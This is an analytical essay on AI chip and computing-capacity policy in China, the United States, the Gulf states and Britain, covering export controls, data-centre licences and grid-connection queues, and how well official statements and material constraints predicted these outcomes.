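Chinese AI developers found several ways to work with less computing power, including designing models that need fewer calculations. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. Its 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, are divided among many specialised parts, and it uses only about 37 billion of them for each word or piece of a word. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed to comply with American rules.

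Chinese firms could also rent Nvidia chips abroad. A company in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing any, and this became more common after 2022, when the American restrictions began.

A third was to link many weaker chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable system had 72 chips. By outside estimates, Huawei's system does more calculations in total but uses about four times as much power, a trade-off that suits a country with plenty of electricity. DeepSeek is also developing its own chip, according to The Straits Times.

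Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia wherever they could. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices. Small numbers of H200s also reached the mainland through intermediaries. Like the Brazilians who bought smuggled PCs, these buyers preferred foreign hardware to the domestic alternatives.

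### The American rule of November 2026

The licence rule that Washington announced on 16 November restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent Nvidia chips abroad. Kok and colleagues describe the reaction. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the next generations of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and said, "It sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-East Asia.

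An analyst at the investment bank Maybank expects Chinese companies to compete for the capacity that remains in China. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba should cope best because they own data centres. Start-ups like Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent capacity from their rivals.

Beijing's own block on the H200 was easier to maintain while firms could get nearly a third of their computing power abroad. As the rule shrinks that supply, the shortage becomes a stronger argument for admitting the chips in Hong Kong. But the rule also gives supporters of self-reliance new evidence that American supplies cannot be trusted. France went ahead with its national computer programme even after Washington relaxed its refusal, whereas China now faces tighter restrictions.

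### How the import block scores

In December 2025, China's official statements supported conflicting forecasts about whether it would accept Nvidia's chips. Its domestic plans stressed self-reliance, as the front page of the *People's Daily* had during the trade dispute of 2018 and 2019, and implied that Beijing would limit imports. But in July a spokesman for the embassy in Washington had said that China favoured "mutual benefit and win-win outcomes through cooperation" and opposed turning technology into a weapon. Someone who relied on such statements would have expected China to welcome the chips.

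The constraint data implied large imports. Demand was soaring, SMIC could not meet it, and no Chinese chip matched the H200.

Beijing kept most of the chips out but let in a few. The domestic statements were a much better guide to the direction of policy. On commitment, they were right about the system of case-by-case approvals, while the shortage explains why Beijing made an exception for training. A forecaster needed to consider both the statements and the shortage to foresee a small quota, and could not have predicted its size from either.

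China's official statements correctly predicted the block on Nvidia imports, since only small numbers of chips got through. On self-reliance, the constraints again gave the right prediction, because Chinese chipmakers could not fill the gap. Their customers paid triple the old price for Nvidia servers, rented chips in other countries and ordered weaker cards by the million.

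## The United States: chip exports to China and the Gulf

No government has better access to AI chips than that of the United States. Nvidia and its main rivals are American companies, and although the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures their best chips, American export law also covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Washington can therefore allow or refuse sales to China, and since 2022 it has done both, so the size of its chip supply doesn't predict its policy. A forecaster who distrusts official statements has to look instead at the material interests of the country and its companies.

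Most of these interests favoured selling. Nvidia earned $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, 13% of its revenue. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, the metals in the magnets of cars, missiles and wind turbines, and can withhold them. Huawei gains customers when Nvidia loses them. Official statements mostly favoured refusing, on grounds of national security. The two kinds of evidence therefore gave opposite forecasts for most of these decisions:

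| Date | American decision | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Lower limits, plus licences for Chinese-owned firms abroad and for the Gulf | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with limits for most of the world | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China | Tighter |
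| May 2025 | No enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case, with a 25% tariff | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

### The first controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, issued the first controls. Sullivan's speech predicted the decision much better than Nvidia's revenue did.

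BIS now rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rule also considered how fast chips exchange data with each other, so Nvidia reduced that speed and sold China the H800. In October 2023 BIS set a limit of 4,800 TPP regardless of connection speed, which ruled out the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400.

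In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the controls to most of the world and to the weights (learned numbers) of the most advanced closed AI models. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, faced a default national limit of 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s.

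Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. President Trump was in Riyadh that day to announce AI deals with Saudi Arabia that the limit would have restricted. Material interests pointed to this outcome, since chip companies and partner governments had all protested, but so did the change of president. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months the announcement mattered more than the published regulation.

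### The H20 ban and its reversal

On his first day in office, Trump ordered officials to find and close loopholes in export controls. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China "for the indefinite future", and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Official statements predicted this decision better than interests did.

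Washington's April restriction on H20 sales to China was meant to last indefinitely but lasted three months. That same month, in response to Trump's tariffs, China began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week. In July Nvidia said that Washington had promised to license the H20, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the change was part of the agreement over magnets. A forecaster who looked up China's share of rare-earth refining years earlier could have concluded that Washington would eventually have to give something up, but could not have learned from it when Beijing would use its advantage or what it would get in return.

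Huawei's output was harder to interpret because it could support either policy. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Supporters of the ban could conclude that China had no substitute for Nvidia, so refusing to sell would work, while supporters of sales could conclude that there was still time to keep Chinese developers on American chips and software. Predicting which policy Washington would choose requires knowing what it wants, which is Gallo's objection to forecasting from constraints.

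In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales, and said he had first asked for 20%. Neither kind of evidence predicted this payment, since no earlier statement had suggested it and it is hard to see it as a response to any shortage. The government did not turn the demand into a regulation, and Beijing soon discouraged its companies from buying the H20, so little money was at stake.

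### The H200 and the 25% tariff

The rare-earth dispute returned in the autumn. In late September Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and in October China responded with much broader rare-earth controls. After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, each side suspended its measures for a year, with the American rule on hold until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

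On 8 December, with the truce already in place, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20. On the same day the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling H100s and H200s to China.

The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences, but they would now judge each application on its merits for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The exporter had to show that the sales would not delay American customers' orders, and that shipments of the chip to China would not exceed half of those to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples of every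 shipment.

The testing requirement also made the payment possible. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips had to enter the United States for testing before going to China. According to AsiaOne, the government charged a 25% tariff on their entry. The tariff on the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026 would come to roughly $600 million, far too little in a federal budget of trillions to explain the policy.

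Nvidia wanted to sell, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months. But Nvidia's interest and the competition from Huawei had both existed all year, so someone who gave them great weight would have expected some opening without knowing which chip would be allowed or when. The written policy was a misleading guide until Trump announced the change, and BIS published the rule 38 days later. In the 1970s, by contrast, old written guidance held up a French computer for more than a year after Kissinger had said he would look favourably on it.

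### The Nvidia affair

In late October 2026 The New York Times reported that Huang had a close relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of Megaspeed, and that American intelligence agencies had determined that she was passing information to Beijing. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that buys Nvidia chips, had already faced claims that it was illegally sending them to China, which it denied. On 8 November Trump said the FBI was investigating.

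Huang resigned on 12 November, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over as interim chief executive. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports about his relationships, and China has denied trying to entrap him (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). Megaspeed's accounts, cited in the same article, show no revenue in 2023 and $294 million in 2024, while its assets grew about 90-fold to almost $3 billion.

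Huang was chief executive again by 3 December, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and had never given Alice Huang confidential information. Senators from both parties were hostile. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that "our national security was jeopardized", while Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put profits ahead of security.

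### The rule of 16 November

Four days after Huang resigned, BIS filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train its V3 model would have been more than twice the limit.

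Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites. An operator also needs a licence if it buys the chips for another purpose and later switches to serving Chinese customers. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Almost all sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licences, unless the customer is an American company.

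Much of this was predictable. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), calls the November rule "long-awaited". In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bipartisan bill to extend chip controls to cloud computing. The H200 rule that same week required exporters to list remote users based in China. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever they are. These signs came from bills, rules and guidance, while the president was talking about selling more chips.

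Material interests weighed against the rule. China's suspension of its broadest rare-earth controls had been due to end on 10 November, which gave Washington a reason to be careful. Trump and Xi were about to meet again, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Nvidia and its partners also stood to lose customers across South-East Asia.

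The scandal probably determined when the rule was issued. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could hardly have drafted such a technical rule in the 18 days after the first newspaper report, so officials must have started earlier. But the scandal made delay politically damaging for Trump and weakened the company that had lobbied hardest against controls. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the official announcement, supports this reading. It credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although BIS normally writes its own. This suggests, without proving it, that the White House no longer trusted the Commerce Department to handle the matter.

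Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the H200 to China was also hard to foresee, because the government had not withdrawn the licences. The sales Nvidia gave up had been about 2% of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, so its interest in the Chinese market was much weaker than in early 2025.

### How the forecasts did in Washington

Official statements implied that Washington would keep its best chips from China and close loopholes, while material interests implied that it would sell. The statements correctly predicted the controls of 2022 and 2023, the H20 ban and the remote-access rule. Material interests correctly predicted the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, the return of H20 sales and the opening to H200 sales. Neither predicted the 15% payment, the date of the remote-access rule or Nvidia's decision to stop shipping.

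Official statements predicted the direction of policy slightly better, partly because one aim never changed. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits even when Trump was most willing to sell. But a forecaster relying on statements would have missed every loosening of export controls.

The best evidence of Washington's commitment came from texts that had legal effect or had been put to a vote, such as the House bill and the May guidance, rather than from speeches or trade figures. These texts are closer to statements than to constraints, and they fit the idea that costly signals deserve more trust. They were a worse guide when Washington was loosening controls, because announcements overrode the published AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and the written policy on the H200 that December.

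Washington's licences allowed the sale of roughly a million H200s to China, and Nvidia wanted to sell them, but Beijing let in few. Neither the licences nor Nvidia's interest in selling predicted how many chips would be delivered. The best predictor in this case was the Chinese government's commitment to self-reliance.

The next test is whether Washington will tighten controls. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said on 29 November that it would if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expects both parties to support new legislation in the next Congress. Only the government can judge whether Hassett's condition has been met, so his promise is easy to make. The hostility of both parties in the Senate hearing is better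 evidence that controls will tighten.

### The Gulf: energy and money, but no chips

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are in the opposite position to the United States. They have cheap energy and state investment funds, but depend on American licences for chips. Both announced AI plans during Trump's visit in May 2025. The UAE's main AI company, G42, plans to build a five-gigawatt data-centre campus near Abu Dhabi, including a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE for the American developer OpenAI. Saudi Arabia has a new state-owned AI company, Humain. The UAE's chip figure below comes from press reports of a preliminary agreement.

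| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced capacity | 5 gigawatts, no date for completion | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, 6 by 2034 |
| Announced chips | Up to 500,000 a year | Several hundred thousand over five years |
| Licence of November 2025 | Up to 35,000 for G42 | Up to 35,000 for Humain |

The licences cover Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent. Including its share of the server, cooling and networking, a GB300 needs roughly two kilowatts, so 35,000 of them would use about 70 megawatts. That is about a third of the power for the first 200-megawatt phase of the Abu Dhabi campus and 1.4% of the power planned for the whole campus. Microsoft, an American company, obtained licences for its own data centres in the UAE two months before G42 did.

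Six months passed between the announcements and G42's licence. American officials worried that chips or computing power would reach China through the Gulf, and wanted the UAE to match its domestic spending with investment in the United States. G42 had already tried to ease the security concern by removing Huawei equipment and selling its stakes in Chinese companies, a costly signal in Fearon's sense. The day after the Saudi crown prince visited the White House, Washington gave G42 and Humain the same chip limit, although their projects were at different stages. The equal limits seem to reflect diplomacy more than an estimate of how many chips either company could use.

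Electricity will matter later, as the Abu Dhabi campus grows. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's present demand. The first 200 megawatts are 4% of the campus, so they would add only about 1% to national demand.

The UAE kept close to its schedule. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in October that the first 200 megawatts were due to operate in 2026. On 8 December G42's data-centre company, Khazna, said that it had finished the two buildings and was starting to test their power and cooling, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate. Finishing the buildings is only part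 of delivery, but any delay to the first phase seems likely to be months at most.

The builders managed this despite a war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran struck back at targets in the Gulf, and in March Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. The war created a physical risk that a count of megawatts would not have included, and it threatened the sea route for most of the region's oil exports. It may still raise insurance costs or put off customers. It did not stop investment in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI signed several agreements in the autumn. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing a share in a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

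Money is a tighter limit in Saudi Arabia. The government planned a deficit of 2.3% of GDP for 2025 and by that September expected 5.3%, or about $65 billion. Huang has put the cost of one gigawatt of AI data centres at $50 billion or more, so Humain's target for 2030 would cost around $100 billion, some of it from foreign partners. The 35,000 chips in the first licence would cost perhaps $2 billion, which the kingdom can easily afford. For now the licence limits how many chips the kingdom can buy, but the Saudi budget could become the limit if Washington approved several hundred thousand.

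Statements from the UAE and Saudi governments implied fast building on a huge scale, while the constraint data implied that chips would arrive slowly and only with American approval. The statements were right about direction, as were the data on energy and capital. The licences were a better guide to commitment than the announced chip volumes, though both governments did put up money. The UAE's statement has been nearly right about delivery of the first phase, but the licences give reason to doubt the rest. Humain's main targets are for 2030 and 2034, so they cannot be scored yet.

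### Can another government's politics be a material constraint?

For G42, an American licence is a material constraint, much like a power line, because it allows a known number of chips and nothing can run without it. Papic calls this kind of constraint geopolitical.

Export licences are a poor constraint to forecast from because the rules can change within months. Washington enforced the H20 ban for only three months and withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule after four, whereas a shortage of power lines lasts for years. A large data centre takes one to three years to build, so a Gulf government has to start construction before it knows which licensing rules will apply when the building is ready.

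The remote-access rule shows the same problem. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, EconoTimes reports. Since November, the Abu Dhabi campus has needed Washington's permission to serve large Chinese customers, a requirement the UAE had no say in. Anyone forecasting the campus's revenue from Chinese demand in October would also have had to forecast American politics.

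A practical answer is to count only licences already granted as material evidence, since they show how many chips can legally arrive. Licences that a government expects should enter the forecast as a probability, estimated from American statements, bills and interests. The Gulf forecast can then be no better than the forecast of Washington's decisions. Material evidence and official statements disagreed on most of those decisions since 2022, and each was right about half the time.

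## The United Kingdom: supercomputers, growth zones and the grid

The United States counted the United Kingdom among the eighteen close allies that could buy AI chips almost freely, so British projects have not had to wait for American licences as those in the Gulf did. They have had to wait for money and electricity instead. A public supercomputer in Edinburgh depended on funding to go ahead, and the private data centres that ministers were counting on were delayed because they needed electricity.

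### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023 the Conservative government promised the University of Edinburgh an exascale computer, one that performs at least a billion billion calculations a second. It was to cost £800 million, and installation was to start in 2025. The university spent £31 million preparing to house it.

Labour won the July 2024 election and that August shelved the computer, along with about £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers for AI research. According to Holyrood's *Scottish supercomputer project hit by £1.3bn UK Government budget cut*, the science department said its budget had never included the money, and a spokesperson blamed billions of pounds of "unfunded commitments". The Conservatives replied that the department had underspent its budget. A week before the cuts, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, had said he was putting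 AI at the heart of the government's growth plans.

Ten months later the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, committed up to £750 million to a very similar machine, as Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge* reported in June 2025. Building work began in June 2026. EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, expects the site to be finished in autumn 2027 and the computer to be about 50 times as powerful as ARCHER2, the current national machine (*UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh*, 2026). That puts the project at least two years behind the original schedule.

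Would the public finances have predicted any of this? The table compares the three decisions with two standard measures, in rounded official figures.

| | October 2023 | August 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government borrowing in the latest full year | about £130 billion | about £120 billion | about £150 billion |
| Interest rate on ten-year government debt | about 4.5% | just under 4% | about 4.5% |
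| Decision on the computer | Promised | Shelved | Restored |

Predictions based only on these two measures would have been wrong all three times. The government promised the computer when borrowing was expensive, dropped it when borrowing was cheaper, and brought it back when both measures had got worse. National totals were unlikely to predict these decisions, because £800 million is less than 0.1% of a year's public spending.

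More detailed financial evidence predicted the cut better. Four days before it, Reeves told Parliament that the previous government had left a £22 billion gap in that year's budget, which made cuts to new projects likely. Her claim was itself an official statement, and the Conservatives disputed it. A forecaster could also have asked in 2023 whether the science department's budget had a line for the computer. By the department's account it had none, so the promise had never become a funding commitment. The university had paid the £31 million, so it was weak evidence that ministers would pay the rest.

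The restoration was harder to foresee from financial data. In October 2024 Reeves changed the government's borrowing rules to separate investment from day-to-day spending, which let it borrow more for things like buildings and computers. This loosened a financial constraint far faster than France had loosened its energy constraint by building reactors. By June 2026 the government had set its investment budgets to the end of the decade, and both the finances and the official statements suggested that construction would go ahead.

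### The capacity goals

The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025 and largely accepted. It set a goal of expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, so the network, which had lost £500 million in funding the previous August, was a priority again. A forecaster who read the plan would have had good reason to expect the government to revive the Edinburgh computer, which it did five months later.

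The plan also introduced AI Growth Zones, areas where the government promises data-centre developers help with planning permission and power. There are now five, in England, Scotland and Wales.

In July 2025 the Compute Roadmap set a much larger goal of 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030. All of Britain's data centres together now have about 2 gigawatts. At the average cost of £9.5 million a megawatt that the energy regulator uses, 6 gigawatts would cost about £57 billion, or 76 times the Edinburgh budget. Companies would have to pay for nearly all of it, so the government could not meet the target alone.

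### Stargate UK and the Loughton site

OpenAI, the British data-centre company Nscale and Nvidia announced Stargate UK in September 2025. OpenAI said it would "explore" using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips early in 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. The companies named only one site, Cobalt Park in north-east England, which has about 35 megawatts of capacity. At roughly two kilowatts each, 31,000 chips would need about 62 megawatts.

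In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), a newsletter for building contractors, cites government figures for late 2025 in which very large business users in Britain paid 21.76p per kilowatt-hour. This was the highest price among the 14 countries compared and more than twice the median of 10.47p. From April 2027 the government plans to cut the price by up to 2.4p in Scottish growth zones and 1.4p in the North East, which would close about a fifth and an eighth of the gap with the median.

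Regulation is a less convincing reason for the pause. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* links this reason to the government's decision in March not to give AI developers open access to copyrighted works. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory argument "laughable", since other European countries have similar copyright problems. Bill McCluggage, a former government IT official, thought OpenAI was also reducing its risks before selling shares to the public, and perhaps pressing ministers for more support.

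The pause was unsurprising because OpenAI's agreement with the government was explicitly non-binding and nobody had applied for planning permission to expand Cobalt Park or started building there.

The Loughton project in Essex was further along, since it had a site and a customer. Nscale planned to install 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips and open early in 2027 with 50 megawatts, rising to 90. Microsoft was to be the main tenant. But in March 2026 the site was still a scaffolding yard. UK Power Networks, which runs the local grid, told Nscale it could not supply the power until the early 2030s, according to InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026), which summarises a TechRadar article.

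On 18 October The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out of Nscale's planned Essex data centre. Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, quotes Microsoft as saying that the decision "relates to a single site". Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said it was looking for other power sources. Microsoft gave no public reason (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center*, 2026), but a delay of at least three years would be enough to make most tenants leave.

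Both projects had trouble with electricity. OpenAI complained about its price, but Nscale could not get a connection at Loughton at any price, so the discounts that might bring OpenAI back would not have helped Nscale.

### How the connection queue works

A developer who wants a large amount of power applies to the company that runs the local or national network. Engineers study whether the lines and substations can carry the extra load and what the company would have to build. The developer then receives an offer with a place and a date, and joins the queue by accepting it. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body, manages the queue for the high-voltage network. A power station has to show that it is ready and that the country needs it, but a data centre has only had to show that it is ready, according to *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* by the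 trade association techUK. The association also says that some projects wait up to eight years.

*Curate* (2026), a consultation paper published in July 2026 by the energy regulator, Ofgem, reports that the queue of customers' requests for power tripled from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 in June 2025. About 315 data-centre projects accounted for 73 gigawatts of that, compared with Great Britain's winter peak demand of 45 gigawatts. The 206 projects that wanted more than 100 megawatts each made up 93% of the total.

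The queue has since grown to 75.8 gigawatts across 373 projects, with 8.2 gigawatts scheduled to connect by 2030, according to an Ofgem count published on 7 December and reported by Campbell (2026) in *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds*. Campbell works for Foxglove, a campaign group that opposes the build-out, and compares the total with a government figure for peak demand of 51.5 gigawatts. That figure covers the whole United Kingdom, while Ofgem's figure of 45 gigawatts excludes Northern Ireland.

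### Why the queue overstates demand

Suppose a cloud company wants 100 megawatts near London. Four developers compete for its business, and each applies for a grid connection at three sites in case planners reject one. The queue grows by 1,200 megawatts, but the company will use at most 100.

Ofgem thinks something like this is happening on a large scale. Joining the queue costs little more than the engineering study, while land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than land without them. Some firms apply only to sell the site on, and can make a profit if one project in a large portfolio finds a buyer. Others switch from a different kind of project. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers of battery projects totalling at least 9 gigawatts changed their requests to data centres.

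Ofgem estimates that building everything in the queue would cost £693 billion, or about 23% of Britain's annual GDP. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were expected to spend a total of about $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, reports research by the group Science Works, which found that only 13% of planned British capacity was under construction and that more than two-fifths had no announced tenant.

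NESO says that the pipeline "is likely to significantly overstate peak data centre demand", according to Anthony at GridteamAI. NESO forecasts 8.7 gigawatts of connected data centres in 2036, about an eighth of what the queue contained in July. Britain's wider grid queue, which includes power stations and batteries, is a precedent. It shrank from more than 700 gigawatts to 283 after NESO reformed it, according to *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026). Even then, 210 of the 340 projects with protected connection dates were having their date or connection point changed.

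The queue is a poor measure of how much will get built, but it does delay viable projects. Network companies have to plan for speculative projects as if they were serious, which uses up engineers' time and capacity. A forecaster should treat the 73 gigawatts in the queue as evidence of delay and judge demand from other evidence, such as signed tenants and transformer orders.

Ofgem wants to make the queue a more accurate guide to what will be built by making it expensive to stay in without building. It has proposed that data centres above 40 megawatts deposit £237,500 to £712,500 for each megawatt they request. They would get the money back when they connect and lose it if they drop out. In the example above, a developer with three 100-megawatt sites who built one and abandoned two would lose between £47.5 million and £142.5 million. The deposit would be a costly signal in Fearon's sense.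 Projects would also have to show that they had a credible customer, the finance and the main electrical equipment, or risk losing their place.

Of the 120 organisations and individuals that responded to an earlier outline of the fee, 63% supported it. Ofgem recognises that too high a fee would also burden serious developers. If the fee goes ahead, the queue should become better evidence for forecasters, and a sudden fall in its size would mean that speculators had left, not that demand for data centres in Britain had fallen.

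### The government's response

Unlike Ireland, which restricted new connections, the UK refused to respond to the shortage by approving fewer data centres. In August 2026, Cheryl Cottle-Hunkin started a petition, *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*, to halt approvals of data centres and large batteries outside the growth zones. It passed 10,000 signatures within a week, which obliged the government to reply. The government said on 17 September that it had no plans for a moratorium, because data centres were critical national infrastructure and already faced the same planning scrutiny as other developments. Local councils would go on deciding most applications, and ministers would decide some of the largest. The month before, planners had approved another data centre near Heathrow while Ofgem was warning about pressure on the grid (Koopman, 2026, *Ofgem warns on grid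 squeeze after Heathrow data centre approved*).

On 28 October the new chancellor, John Healey, announced the Data Centre Covenant in his Budget. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) repeats the figure of 6 gigawatts by 2030, which it now presents as what the country needs to protect its national interest. It sets five tests:

1. Pay the full energy costs that the data centre creates, and request only grid capacity it can credibly use.
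2. Invest in the local community, through an agreed plan in the case of "strategic" sites.
3. Meet environmental standards. The total power a new site draws should be no more than 1.3 times what its computers use.
4. Create jobs and apprenticeships, and favour British suppliers.
5. Support national security, partly by giving public services reliable access to computing.

All data centres are encouraged to pass these tests, but only strategic ones have to, and they get government help in return. Most of that help is with the queue for grid connections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). The government will reserve grid capacity for strategic sites, give them capacity that departing projects release, and help them take over other developers' contracts for connections before 2030. In exceptional cases it will allow temporary power generation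 on site. A ministerial control centre, chaired by the AI minister, will oversee the work.

The Treasury has not yet defined "strategic", so it is unclear which sites will qualify. The only penalty it set for failing the tests is losing the help. Most of the measures move existing capacity from one developer to another, and only the on-site generators would add any soon. Developers have already been looking for ways to bypass the grid. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Race for Power* mentions about 117 active cases and enquiries about connecting data centres to the gas network.

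The Covenant came ten days after the news about Microsoft, but Loughton was probably not its cause. Ofgem asked for views on reforming the queue in February, and in March the government consulted on using new legal powers to move important projects forward. Ministers wrote in the consultation, *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*, that they could not let vital projects be "stuck behind non-viable or less-developed projects". Anyone reading these papers would have had seven months' warning of the approach.

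Faster connections may not be enough. Will Stone, who contributed to the Science Works research, told Koopman that "demand for UK compute might be low too". If so, the grid is the main obstacle for sites like Loughton that have had a customer, but many others would stay empty even with a connection. The Covenant offers little to a company put off by the price of electricity, and under its first test data centres are expected to cover more of their own costs.

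### The four questions for Britain

The 2023 statement implied that the Edinburgh supercomputer would arrive from 2025, but the project was shelved, restored and started late. The national finances gave no useful forecast of this. Official statements were the better guide to policy direction, since Conservative and Labour ministers both said they wanted more public computing, even in the month of the cut. The missing budget line was a correct sign in 2024 that the project was at risk, and the Action Plan was a correct sign of renewed commitment in 2025. The official promise has so far been right about the kind of machine and wrong about the date, and the rest can't be judged until the machine is running.

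For the private data centres, ministers' statements implied 6 gigawatts by 2030, with Stargate UK and Loughton among the first large sites. The constraint data pointed to long waits, high prices and slow building. One of those two projects is now on hold and the other has lost its customer. The constraint data was clearly a better guide to delivery than the statements, provided that the forecaster used waiting times and prices. A forecaster who took the 73 gigawatts as a measure of future building would have been less accurate than the government.

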